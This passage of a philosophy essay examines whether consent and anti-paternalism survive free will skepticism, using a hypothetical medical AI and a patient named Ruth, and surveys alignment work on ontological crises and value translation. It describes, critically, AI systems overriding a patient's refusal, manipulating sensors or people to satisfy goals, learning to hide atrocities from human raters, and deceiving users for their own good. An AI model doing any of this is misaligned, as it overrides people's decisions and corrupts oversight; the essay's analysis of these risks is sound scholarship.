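The leading explanations of why promises bind don't appeal to sourcehood either. Liberman (2020) describes several. David Hume pointed to the damage that breaking promises does to people's reputations. John Rawls thought that promise-breakers take unfair advantage of a valuable social practice. T. M. Scanlon's account depends on the expectations that a promise creates. Joseph Raz held that people can bind themselves because it is desirable that they be able to, although Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, doubts that this explanation is enough. If Mustard's neighbour has sold her car because she is relying on him, he has a reason to turn up, whatever caused him to promise.

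A similar explanation works for consent. The power to permit some things and forbid others lets a woman have an operation, play rugby or sleep with someone without giving everybody else the same access to her body, and she needs this power just as much if her choices have causes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is puzzling that people seem able to create an obligation directly, by an act of will. Libertarian free will would not make this less puzzling, because it is no easier to see how an uncaused "I promise" creates an obligation than how a caused one does.

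Coates considers a more modest proposal, that people only have the power to make it *good* to keep their promises. He suspects that they would then also have the power to act in ways that make blame a good response, and that there would be little difference between skeptics and some compatibilists. That is probably true, and Pereboom's forward-looking responsibility is already close to what some compatibilists defend. But skeptics and compatibilists can still disagree about basic desert.

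A skeptic can also explain why manipulation might release Mustard from his promise when a normal upbringing would not. If his neighbour paid the neuroscientists, she is in much the same position as the gunman, because she got the promise by interfering with Mustard. Pereboom mentions several compatibilists who give a similar explanation of Plum's case, but his example of a machine that came into existence by chance is a problem for them.

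The machine seems to make more difference in Mustard's case. Suppose a random electrical fault makes him slightly more generous than usual on the morning he promises. He is then like anyone who makes a promise in a good mood, and a good mood doesn't release people from their promises. Promises and consent govern what people may demand of each other and do to each other, so it makes sense that interference by another person should count against a promise or consent in a special way. Basic desert, by contrast, is supposed to depend on the wrongdoer alone.

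This answer is less clear if the neuroscientists acted without the neighbour's knowledge. She has done nothing wrong and may have no other way to reach the hospital. Some people will say that Mustard must still drive her, and others that he only has to help her find another driver. A skeptic could accept either view without concluding that ordinary promises are not binding.

### Setting ends and rational consent

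In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Pereboom appealed to Kant's idea that people matter morally because they can set their own ends, that is, decide by reasoning what to aim for. Determinism doesn't remove this capacity. Ruth has decided to spend her remaining time at home, and a doctor who treats her by force makes her body serve an aim he has chosen for her. Coates notes that Pereboom has since moved towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. The appeal to Kant is therefore more useful to other skeptics, one of whom has developed it in detail.

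Vilhauer (2013), in *The People Problem*, starts from Kant's principle that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. He takes this to mean that we may treat them only in ways they would rationally consent to. Kant sometimes defined a person as someone who can be held responsible for actions, which would make the principle useless to a free will skeptic. Vilhauer thinks Kant didn't need this definition, because a person can instead be defined as someone who sets their own ends free from the undue influence of other people, though not from the laws of nature.

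Vilhauer then argues that consent can matter even when nobody is responsible for giving it. He describes a man whom a cult has kidnapped and brainwashed into accepting his own enslavement. His rescuers take him away and make him undergo therapy to undo the brainwashing, which he refuses. Vilhauer thinks they are right to do this, because the man would have agreed to the therapy if he had been thinking rationally. The argument runs as follows:

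1. What the man would rationally agree to matters more here than what he actually agrees to.
2. People can be morally responsible only for what they actually do, so he is not responsible for this hypothetical consent.
3. Consent can therefore have moral force without anyone being morally responsible for it.

Vilhauer argues that it matters what a brainwashed man would have agreed to if he had thought rationally about his situation, even though he could not have done so while brainwashed. This is his reply to a possible objection that hypothetical consent matters only if the man could have thought rationally, and that this ability requires free will.

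This argument concerns hypothetical consent, which may matter because it shows what is good for the man or what he really cares about. A patient who signs a consent form, by contrast, makes an operation permissible that was not permissible before. Coates could accept everything Vilhauer says about the brainwashed man and still insist that actual consent requires responsibility. Vilhauer thinks there is no good reason to insist on this once hypothetical consent turns out not to require it. But his account of independence is a better answer, because it explains why threats and brainwashing invalidate actual consent while ordinary causes do not.

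Hypothetical consent could also be dangerous for Ruth. An AI might claim that she would accept the treatment if she were rational, and then treat her in the name of her own autonomy. Vilhauer sees this risk and sets a very high standard for overriding actual consent. He observes that people often call a view irrational merely because they are prejudiced against it. He thinks that others should assume a person's decision is rational when in doubt, and that societies should tolerate a good deal of disagreement about what is rational, as they do when people vote or choose whom to marry.

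Ruth's case is well inside that area of disagreement. The AI may know that she would live for ten more years and enjoy them, but that doesn't make it irrational for her to refuse them, just as higher pay doesn't make it irrational to turn down a job to stay near friends.

### Rights without duties

Consent normally works by releasing someone from a duty. Ruth's surgeon has a duty not to cut her, and she releases him from it if she agrees to an operation. Pereboom accepts that determinism threatens moral obligation, because people may have only the duties they are able to fulfil. If nobody has any duties, consent cannot release anyone from them.

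Nelkin argues in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* that the problem would remain even if determinism were false. The ability to fulfil a duty seems to be a matter of control, so if chance can't give people the control that desert requires, it probably can't give them this ability either. She then asks whether anyone can have rights if nobody has duties. A castaway alone on an island still has a right to life, because anyone who arrived would have a duty not to kill her. But if the idea of a duty were incoherent, her right would seem to be incoherent too.

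Pereboom answers that there can be rights without duties. In his account of friendship, a commitment to help and the possibility of protest replace obligation. A patient's rights could work similarly. Doctors can commit to treating competent adults only with permission, and a patient can protest if her doctor breaks that commitment. When she consents, she gives up that ground for protest.

However, Pereboom still counts respect for rights as one good outcome among others. Nelkin illustrates the difficulty with Philippa Foot's distinction between "see to it that there is no shouting" and "don't shout". Sometimes the best way to follow the first instruction is to shout. Similarly, an AI that treated rights this way might override Ruth's refusal to prevent someone else from overriding the refusals of two other patients. Vilhauer's Kantian skeptic can object to this more easily than Pereboom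 can.

*Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* goes further and recommends that skeptics stop making moral claims about people altogether. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* questions whether the supposed threat to obligation matters when people are deciding what to do. In any case, a general loss of obligation would not favor paternalists, because it would remove both the duty to leave Ruth alone and any duty to give her ten more years.

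### Reasons to leave people alone

The case against paternalism has several possible foundations, and probably not all of them depend on the origin of people's choices. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Mill's example of a man about to cross a rotten bridge. It seems acceptable to stop him to make sure he knows about its condition. If he knows and still wants to cross, many people think he should be free to do so. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism, the view that others may protect adults from the results of their involuntary choices but may not interfere with their voluntary ones.

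Feinberg held that a choice is less voluntary if it involves coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. He did not include having a cause among these factors. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Richard Arneson objects that an enormous moral difference then depends on whether a choice falls just above or just below the line. Begon adds that where people draw the line may reflect their existing distrust of certain groups, or of anyone who makes certain choices. An AI that took every refusal of a good treatment as evidence of confusion would make this mistake on a large scale.

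#### People know their own good best

Mill's argument that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests doesn't require them to be the ultimate source of their choices. A person can know that she hates hospitals whatever caused her to hate them. But because the AI predicts Ruth's health better than she can, the argument mainly supports telling her what it has found. It still gives her some protection on questions where she has better evidence, such as how much it means to her to sleep in her own bed or to stop being a patient.

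#### People value running their own lives

Many people want to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. Arneson observes that a person's settled values may even include a liking for impulsive decisions, and concludes that such a person might not welcome protection from all their rash choices. People who want to decide for themselves want their own judgment and preferences to shape their lives. That can happen in a deterministic world, where people's judgments are among the causes of what they do.

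If Ruth values this kind of control, treating her by force would take something from her that the forecast of ten good years may have left out. An AI that cared only about outcomes would have to count that loss, but it might still conclude that the ten years are worth more, particularly if it expected her anger to fade.

#### Adults have equal standing

Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is offensive because of its motive. A paternalist substitutes their own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, because they think their own judgment is better. Hiding a friend's cigarettes is paternalistic in this sense even if the friend has said she wants to give up. In an example from Daniel Groll, a doctor operates on an unconscious patient because he is afraid she will refuse when she wakes up. This is also paternalistic, even if she would have agreed. An AI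 could avoid contradicting Ruth by arranging her treatment before anyone asked her, but on Shiffrin's view this would be no better than contradicting her.

Jonathan Quong similarly argues that paternalism treats an adult as though she lacked the ability to plan her life, revise her plans and pursue them rationally, and so gives her an inferior status. None of these abilities requires her to be the ultimate source of her choices. If nobody is, then Ruth's doctors aren't either, and they can't claim a higher status on that basis.

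One objection is that people sometimes reason badly, so distrusting their judgment may not be insulting. The AI may be right that it judges medical matters better than Ruth does. Begon discusses the response that a person's autonomy gives others an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons even if those are sound. A man may correctly believe that his sister is about to marry the wrong person. He can tell her so, but it would be wrong to lock her in her room on her wedding day. Similarly, the AI can use its better judgment to advise Ruth, but that judgment doesn't give it the authority to decide for her.

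This ground offers Ruth the most protection, because it doesn't weaken as forecasts improve. Accepting it also takes the most faith, since someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will want to know why authority should count for so much when respecting it means losing ten years of life.

#### People need protection from domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses "domination" to mean being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will. A slave whose kind master never gives him an unwelcome order is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time. Vilhauer's idea of autonomy as independence from the undue influence of others is close to this, and neither idea involves independence from causes.

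If an AI may override any refusal it thinks unwise, every patient depends on its goodwill, including patients it never overrides. This is a good reason to deny it that power over Ruth, but the reason concerns unchecked power more than the individual decision. It would have less force against a court that could order treatment only on published grounds, after hearing from Ruth and subject to appeal. Anyone who thinks even the court should leave her alone would also have to rely on her equal standing.

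### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly rejects much of this without relying on determinism. *Against Autonomy* (Conly 2013) opposes the tradition from Mill of respecting people's decisions when they affect only themselves. She defends coercive paternalism because, she argues, people often reason badly. They want to be healthy and to have money when they are old, but they make choices that defeat these aims. On her view, coercion can therefore help people reach goals they already have.

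In the Jacobin interview *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), Conly compares liberty to toothpaste, which would be worthless if there were a better way to protect teeth. In her view, a particular liberty is valuable only if it does more good than harm. The liberty to vote passes this test easily, but she would ban cigarettes and limit portion sizes in restaurants. Leiby (2026), reviewing her more recent book, *The Limits of Liberty*, explains that it starts from the thought that the world is in or close to a state of emergency.

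Conly's argument does not depend on whether people have libertarian free will. A smoker who underestimates his risk of cancer makes the same mistake whether or not his choice was determined, and a smoker whose choices are fully determined may still estimate the risk accurately. Coming to doubt libertarian free will therefore gives no new reason to agree with Conly, because it provides no evidence about how often people make such mistakes.

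People can share a goal and still disagree about its importance. A smoker who wants to live a long time may also want to enjoy his evenings, and may accept some risk to his health to do so. If the state decides that health must come first, it changes the weight he gives to his own values, which goes beyond helping him get what he wants. Conly has a better case where someone has made a definite error, such as misreading a statistic, and would choose differently without it.

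A ban on cigarettes also differs from what the AI could do to Ruth because citizens can debate a ban in public and vote to repeal it, and it applies to everybody. It makes one product harder to get and doesn't require anyone to do anything to a smoker's body.

Conly's argument doesn't apply if Ruth refuses treatment because she would rather be at home, since she has made no error. The argument is stronger if she overestimates the side effects. Suppose she thinks the treatment causes constant pain in half of patients, when the true figure is one in fifty. An AI that knew this could show her the figures and introduce her to people who have had the treatment. If she changed her mind, nobody would need to force her. If she still refused, the AI could no longer assume her reason was the mistake about pain.

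## What to do with a value whose object does not exist

The reasons for leaving Ruth alone don't require libertarian free will, but an AI's goal might. Suppose an AI told to respect free choices took "free" in the libertarian sense and then concluded that no choices are free. It could override everyone's choices and still satisfy its goal, just as a forester told not to disturb unicorns could cut down every tree. People who stop believing in libertarian freedom have a similar problem, and philosophers have mostly approached it by asking what "free will" refers to.

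### Witches and whales

People once thought whales were fish. When they learned that whales are mammals, they kept the word "whale" and corrected the belief. People also once thought some of their neighbours had magical powers, and called them witches. When they gave up that belief, they concluded that there had never been any witches, although the neighbours were real.

*Free will eliminativism* (Caruso, 2015) uses these examples to introduce two theories of reference. On a descriptive theory, which suits "witch", a word refers to whatever fits the main beliefs people associate with it, so if those beliefs are badly wrong, it refers to nothing. On a causal-historical theory, which suits "whale", someone first attaches the word to a thing, perhaps by pointing at it, and later speakers go on referring to that thing even if most of their beliefs about it are false.

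Surveys suggest that people take their choices to be undetermined, and Shaun Nichols assumes that they are mistaken. Whether free will then doesn't exist, or exists but isn't what we thought, depends on which of two theories of reference is right. Nichols thinks that neither is right for every sentence, and experiments suggest that speakers switch between the two ways of referring even when they use the same word. Both conclusions about free will can therefore be true. According to Deery (2022), Nichols would let people choose between them based on their practical interests at the time. Nichols calls this view discretionism.

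Caruso replies that "free will" fails to refer on both the descriptive and the causal-historical theories of reference. On the descriptive theory, it fails because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical theory, whether the words refer depends on what people first attached them to. People couldn't point at free will as they could at a whale, and Caruso thinks they probably attached the words to their own experience of acting freely, in which their choices seem undetermined. If no choice is undetermined, that experience is an illusion and the words refer to nothing.

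Caruso supports this with a thought experiment about people who can respond to reasons just as we do, but whose actions all feel like moving the pointer on a Ouija board, with no sense of doing it themselves. He doubts that any of them would have thought of free will. That is plausible, but it shows only that the experience led people to introduce the term "free will". People have the word "sunrise" because the sun seems to climb into the sky, and there are still sunrises even though the sun does not climb. Terence Horgan also denies that the experience of choosing is libertarian. Deery reports him as holding that people misinterpret an experience that could be perfectly accurate in a deterministic world.

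Nichols also has critics on the other side. *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will* questions whether he can consistently hold that both parties speak truly and only appeared to disagree. McCormick, who objected that the quarantine model neglects victims, thinks the choice between the readings is a moral one. People who want to give up the term "free will" worry about harming wrongdoers who don't deserve it, while people who want to keep the term worry about failing the wrongdoers' victims. She thinks the second concern matters more.

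Her way of deciding the question gives a clearer result for consent than for punishment. A thief may suffer undeservedly if a court wrongly declares that he has free will, and a hospital that wrongly declares that Ruth has none may let a surgeon operate on her over her objection. Someone whose main concern is undeserved harm therefore has reason to stop using free will to justify punishment, but to keep protecting refusals like Ruth's, whatever we call them.

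We can't settle what people should care about by working out what a word refers to. Women tried for witchcraft needed protection whether "witch" referred to them or to nobody. Ruth has understood the treatment and turned it down, and that remains true whatever philosophers decide about what "free will" refers to.

### Changing the concept

Manuel Vargas accepts that ordinary thinking about free will is partly incompatibilist, and argues that people should change it. According to a review of his book *Building Better Beings*, he separates a diagnostic project, which describes what people are committed to, from a prescriptive one, which works out what they ought to be committed to. He thinks most compatibilists attempt only the first. They try to show that ordinary thinking is already compatibilist, and in his view they fail because part of it isn't. Vargas agrees with them that people can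 be responsible if determinism is true, but he openly proposes replacing part of what people believe. Philosophers call this revisionism, and a review of Nichols's book *Bound* describes Nichols's view as another form of it.

Revisionists can admit that they are changing the subject a little, but they have to show that the new concept can serve the purposes of the old one. Vargas justifies praise and blame by how well these practices develop people's capacity to recognise moral considerations and act on them. That may be a good reason to have the practices, but it doesn't show that a thief should suffer when his suffering wouldn't develop this capacity in anyone. A retributivist will feel that Vargas has discarded the part that mattered. A doctor would hardly notice a revision to the concept of consent, since she already checks whether her patients understand their options and whether anyone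 is pressuring them.

In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery argues that free choices form a real category in nature, which people can investigate and be wrong about. Many biological categories have no single defining feature. Orangutans, for example, share a cluster of features that tend to occur together because of common descent, and an orangutan that lacks one of them is still an orangutan. On Deery's view, people choose freely when they exercise a cluster of capacities that are related in the right ways to each other and to the world. Most people have most of these capacities, so on this view they often choose freely, whatever they believe about causes.

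In the best-known objection to views of this kind, Martians turn out to have been secretly controlling everybody by radio. If "free choice" refers to whatever the standard examples have in common, then radio-controlled choices would be the free ones, which can't be right. Deery thinks his version escapes the objection. If it does, the reason is probably its requirement that the capacities be related to the world in the right ways, since a man under remote control responds to the Martians' plans and not to his own situation.

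If Deery is right, an AI could learn what free choices are by studying people, much as it could learn what orangutans are by studying orangutans. But this would not teach it what valid consent is. Ruth uses all the same capacities when her son threatens her as when he doesn't, so an AI that respected every choice of the natural kind Deery describes might also respect the refusal her son forced on her.

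### Leaving the illusion alone

Smilansky would keep the false belief. *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality of Illusion* sets out his two main claims. The first, dualism, is that people should be partly compatibilists and partly skeptics (he calls skeptics "denialists"). The second, illusionism, is that false beliefs about libertarian free will play a large and mostly useful role in human life.

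*Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism* (Smilansky, 2025) restates the view that compatibilism is right about some cases. A man choosing between schnitzel and spaghetti has all the freedom anyone could want if he can have whichever he prefers. A woman who washes her hands dozens of times an hour becomes freer when therapy cures her, even if the therapy worked by deterministic causes. The case is different for a prisoner who committed his crime deliberately and without excuse, and whose sentence has ruined his life. From a wider perspective, he was always going to do what he did, and Smilansky thinks it is a serious injustice that he should suffer so much for it. Smilansky concludes that people should go on treating each other as responsible, because respect for persons requires it, but should judge each other less harshly.

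This is an attractive position on these values. Ruth's decision looks much more like the choice of lunch than like the prisoner's sentence, since nobody is trying to justify making her suffer. Smilansky's respect for agency includes leaving people real room to act on their own decisions, and he bases it on capacities people have even without libertarian freedom.

He sets illusionism aside in the 2025 paper, although he says in a footnote that his dualism still needs illusion to support it. In *The Reality of Free Will* (2024) he writes that people require illusion "both ethically and pragmatically". He fears that if the truth sank in, offenders would stop blaming themselves and people would lose respect for their own achievements. But he doesn't want anyone to spread false beliefs. In a passage quoted by the website Skeptic Ink, he says the illusions are already "in place".

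*Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* replies that Smilansky's claims about these dangers are empirical and that he assumes them without testing. The essay also objects to his calling compatibilist responsibility "shallow", because it makes little sense to fault it for falling short of libertarian responsibility, which is impossible. I think this second objection is too quick, since a punishment can lack a justification even if nothing could have supplied one. But the essay's worry that illusionism could motivate systematic deception is serious. If ordinary people can't bear the truth, those who know it will be tempted to manage what everyone else believes.

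*Positive Illusions, Perceived Control and the Free Will Debate* examines illusionism in light of research suggesting that some false beliefs about oneself improve well-being, and uses findings about perceived control to argue against Smilansky. People's belief that they have some control over their lives is different from a belief that their choices have no causes. The first belief is often true, so people can have its benefits without any illusion about free will.

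An illusionist philosopher can keep the view from the public by writing only for other philosophers, but some of the millions of people who talk to an AI will ask it whether they have free will. A truthful AI wouldn't have to raise the subject with someone who wants help with a tax return. If someone asked sincerely, it would have to give its real view or openly decline to answer. It could also tell the person many true and reassuring things, such as that their efforts affect what happens to them and that nobody forced them to decide as they did, but it would deceive them if it chose those truths to protect a false belief.

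An AI that valued people's autonomy would have a reason not to shelter them from the facts about autonomy. If it misled someone for their own good, it would be treating them much as the doctor treats the patient he operates on before she can refuse. A person's beliefs about free will also bear on decisions that are theirs to make, such as whether to vote for harsher sentences.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

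Computer scientists have a more technical version of the same problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an AI that has learned classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it can no longer work out which states of the world its goal favours. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains.

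The AI could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only what it perceives, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because developers care about the world, and the AI might manipulate the signal from its sensors rather than change the world. For example, an AI that aimed to hear people call their choices free could succeed by frightening them into saying so.

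He proposes a way to translate the goal. Each model consists of a list of possible states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Construct a translation from new states to old ones, and another from old states to new ones. Either may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.
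2. Use the old model to simulate the new one. Translate a new state into old terms, predict what an action would do there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the predicted observations too.
3. Add up the mismatches, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and grows when one of them gives a low probability to something the other considers likely.
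4. Choose the two translations that make the total as small as possible.
5. Value each new state at the average of the old values, weighted by the probabilities in the translation.

De Blanc's example is a robot that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five places. He ran the procedure ten times from random starting points, and the best result was roughly this:

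| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The robot should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the two models are similar because both describe the same reality.

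That assumption fails when the old model contains something that never existed. Suppose an AI's old model has two kinds of choice, uncaused ones worth 1 and caused ones worth 0, which look alike from outside and never turn into each other. Its new model has only one kind, which the procedure translates as "uncaused" with probability *p*. If the AI translates an old uncaused choice into the new model and back, it gets "uncaused" again with probability *p*. A caused choice comes back as "caused" with probability 1 − *p*. The total mismatch is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.5, so the AI ends up valuing every choice at 0.5.

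This number isn't evidence about anyone's freedom, because the procedure has to match each new state with some combination of old ones, even when a concept has no counterpart. The fact that a concept may have no counterpart is hinted at only by the mismatch, which is about 1.39 in this example and would be zero for a perfect translation. A designer could have the AI stop and ask for help whenever even the best available translation was bad, but de Blanc's method includes no such check.

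The result is better if the old concept was connected to something the AI can observe. Suppose the old model also predicted that people stand by their uncaused choices and complain about their caused ones, while the new model predicts that they stand by choices they made calmly and complain about those they made under threat. The procedure ignores the names of the states and compares only what each model predicts about them, so it will match "uncaused" with "calm" and "caused" with "threatened", and the AI will go on protecting roughly the right choices. Whether consent survives the translation therefore depends on whether the AI had connected freedom with the effects of threats, lies and confusion, or only with the absence of causes.

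### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), describes a similar difficulty when an AI tries to serve someone else's values. People mostly value things they infer and can't observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. They want the friend to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. But "happiness" is part of their own model of the world, and the AI's model may be very different. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to say what in the world, or in the AI's model of it, corresponds to the things in a person's model that they care about.

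An AI can't solve this just by asking people to rate outcomes. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news broadcast, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds where massacres stay out of the news. Similarly, an AI that asked patients whether they felt free to refuse might learn to pressure them in ways they didn't notice.

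Wentworth's hardest case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving this person what they want. He contrasts ghosts with trees. An alien with a completely different science would still notice that trees resemble one another, and that studying one tells you something about others. He thinks there is probably a general method for finding such correspondences, provided it reports an error in cases like ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer.

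The idea of free choice seems to refer partly to something real and partly to something that may not exist. Decisions that people make with understanding and without threats have a good deal in common, and knowing that a decision was of this kind helps predict whether the person will stand by it. The idea also holds that such decisions have no sufficient causes and yet are under the person's control. If there is no libertarian freedom, nothing fits that description. A good translator of this value into an accurate model of the world would find the first part and report an error for the second, but would still have to decide whether the value can do without the second part.

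### Rescuing a value and rewinding a theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that when something people value turns out to be made of something else, they should by default feel about the parts as they felt about the whole. His example is people who value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Scientists then tell them that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair and say that there is no heat, only particles that have no temperature. Or they could say that heat turned out to consist of moving particles, that there is plenty of it in a cup of tea, and that they will go on valuing it. Yudkowsky calls the second response rescuing the utility function, which describes how much an agent values each possible state of the world.

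He names moral responsibility as a real case. People's minds "insist that something called 'free will' is very important" to it, yet he thinks nobody can define free will coherently. He advises finding the best way to connect the feeling with the actual world, rather than discarding it because it came with a faulty picture. To test a proposed connection, he suggests asking what people would have taken for granted if they had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told them to be upset.

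Logic alone doesn't force anyone to redirect a value whose object doesn't exist towards something that does. Yudkowsky compares a confused person with two agents who have resolved the confusion, one by ceasing to care about heat and the other by caring about moving particles. Both are consistent, and neither has any reason to become the other. He addresses his argument to people who are still confused, who will probably prefer to end up like the second. He adds that humans are perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who decides to stop caring about heat still has the old feelings and may realize their mistake. An AI that could modify itself might delete its concern for free choice and have nothing left that could lead it to restore that concern.

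The default changes when the value rests on a mistaken theory. Many scientists once thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. Suppose people had decided that this fluid was what made warm things good, and then learned that it doesn't exist. Arbital recommends that they rewind, which means going back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and connecting it with the real world. They shouldn't look for the most similar fluid, or start valuing electricity because it also flows. Similarly, someone who thought "right" meant "commanded by God" and stops believing in God can go back to their earlier sense of right and wrong without looking for a substitute god.

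When a feeling people were born with turns out to rest on a mistake, they have no more basic value to fall back on. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who instinctively obey a queen because they sense that she knows everything. If they learn that she doesn't, they can only adapt the instinct, for example by obeying queens who know a lot.

### Is libertarian freedom the feeling or the theory?

Libertarian freedom might be like caloric, the fluid that scientists once posited to explain heat. On this account, people begin with the sense that some things are up to them, and with a strong dislike of being forced, tricked or ignored. Some of them then explain this sense by supposing that prior causes don't determine their choices. If they give up that explanation, they can still return to the sense it was meant to explain. They still care whether anyone is forcing them, and they can usually find out.

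Caruso would disagree, since he thinks the experience of choosing is libertarian from the start. If he is right, people are like the aliens and can only adapt a feeling that misrepresents the world. On Horgan's view, the libertarian element would belong to the theory instead. Studies of how people ordinarily think about free will bear on this dispute, but consent may not depend on the outcome. Whether an AI rewinds or rescues, it has to look for something real that explains why people object when others decide for them. Either way, it will find much the same things, including people's wish to live by their own judgment and their vulnerability to others who want to prevent it.

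Desert is more difficult. Some people's sense that a murderer should suffer may depend on thinking that he was the ultimate source of what he did. If so, an AI that looks for the nearest real thing, such as his ability to respond to reasons, may be making the same mistake as the people who turned from caloric to electricity. It would be choosing something similar that can't do what the original was supposed to do. Rewinding to what people care about before they have a theory of ultimate responsibility seems better here. They are angry at the murderer, grieve for his victim and want him stopped. Protest, protection and making amends address much of this. They may not address all of it, because some people want him to suffer even when it would help nobody, and they may have wanted this before they had any theory.

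In another Arbital example, people who value warmth have counted both the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as warmth. When they learn that the two are physically unrelated, they have to decide separately whether to value each one. "Free" may be a similar word, because it is used differently in talk about consent than in talk about desert. An AI that attached a single value to the word would keep or discard consent and desert together, even though the loss of libertarian freedom may undermine desert and leave consent almost unaffected.

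Rewinding is risky, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because some of the best moral ideas grew out of factual mistakes. He mentions that Christian beliefs about the soul helped bring about the movement against slavery. Someone who discarded every principle with a false belief in its history might lose the equal standing of persons too. Kant's account of respect may owe something to his belief in freedom, but Vilhauer has shown that a skeptic can restate much of it without that belief. An AI should at least look for such a restatement before it discards a principle.

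### Whether there has to be an answer

Wei Dai doubts that a value can always be translated into a more accurate picture of the world. He describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because it can't find any coins in the new model. Wei Dai thinks humans may be in a similar position. Evolution put their picture of the world together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to carry their values over to a better one. People also dislike arbitrary moral choices, so a translation that worked but was arbitrary might not satisfy them. He asks why there must be a solution at all, and thinks some despair would be reasonable if there isn't one.

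One reply is that there are too many translations rather than too few, since the robot's owner could give it any number of new goals that would make it pick up coins. That may be right, but Wei Dai's worry remains, because choosing one translation for no good reason is also arbitrary.

Another contributor to that debate points out that it is much harder to deal with something that isn't real than with something that isn't fundamental. This is a good objection to relying too much on the example of heat, which is real and consists of moving particles. If libertarian free will is false, no one is the ultimate source of their actions, so there are no parts of such a person for a retributivist to value instead, just as there are no parts of ghosts for someone who cares about ghosts to value.

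However, discovering that something doesn't exist can be less disruptive than discovering that a real thing must be redescribed. Wei Dai himself doesn't regard losing faith in God as a severe crisis, because a world without gods still contains oneself, other people and ordinary objects, all described as before. Giving up libertarian freedom is similar. An AI that gives it up can still model Ruth, her doctors, her reasons and her son's threat without redescribing her as a cloud of particles, and that is what anyone needs to know to judge whether her refusal is valid. The worry about unreal things therefore counts heavily against a rescue of basic desert and only slightly against a rescue of consent.

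### Following how people would handle it

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, thinks the AI should learn how people would endorse handling a value whose object doesn't exist, rather than impose a general solution. People have often found that things they valued turned out not to exist, and they have views about how to deal with this well. The way they would endorse handling such a case may differ from how they handle it when upset or confused. An AI that used a better picture of the world in ways people didn't trust could do things they would reject, even if it had correctly understood what they wanted.

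Suppose a society justifies almost everything it does by saying that it makes the ancestors happy, and then discovers that the ancestors no longer exist. Its members might give up all these practices. They might keep them all and either drop the justification or treat "making the ancestors happy" as a figure of speech. Or they might keep most of them and change only those that the false belief had distorted. Many people would probably prefer the last option, in which the society would still look after its old people and plant trees but would stop burning good food on graves.

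If people treated free will in this way, they would ask what the belief in libertarian freedom had contributed to each of their practices. It seems to have added little to consent beyond a word for the absence of threats and lies. But it may have persuaded many people that retributive punishment is just even when the suffering helps nobody.

Philosophers who have thought about the loss of free will agree surprisingly widely that consent is worth keeping. Pereboom, Caruso and Vilhauer all want to keep respect for people's decisions, and even Coates treats the loss of consent as an objection to free will skepticism, so he too regards it as something to avoid. They have no similar agreement about whether to try to save desert.

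Ruth's case shows a weakness in Demski's proposal. An AI might predict that people would, after reflection, endorse forcing treatment on patients who are mistaken about their own good, and act on that prediction. This would repeat the misuse of hypothetical consent, with all of humanity in place of one patient. The people whose values the AI is translating are alive, so it can explain what it has come to believe about free will and ask them what they want it to do. Until they answer, it has a good reason to let Ruth's refusal stand, because she can still change her mind while treatment is possible, but nobody can undo an operation.

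## What people mean by free will, and what changes when they doubt it

An AI needs a replacement for libertarian freedom only if people's values relied on that freedom. Philosophers have often judged from experience whether they do. *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) quotes the libertarian Robert Kane, who thinks most ordinary people "start out as natural incompatibilists", who take determinism to rule out free will and responsibility. Other philosophers think ordinary people are compatibilists. Over the past two decades, researchers have tested both claims with surveys and experiments, but nearly all of this work is about blame rather than consent.

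### Blame in a deterministic world

Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues asked people in 2005 to imagine a supercomputer given all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time, and he does. Nichols and Knobe report that 83 percent of participants said Jeremy was morally blameworthy. In this and two other deterministic stories, 60 to 85 percent held the person responsible.

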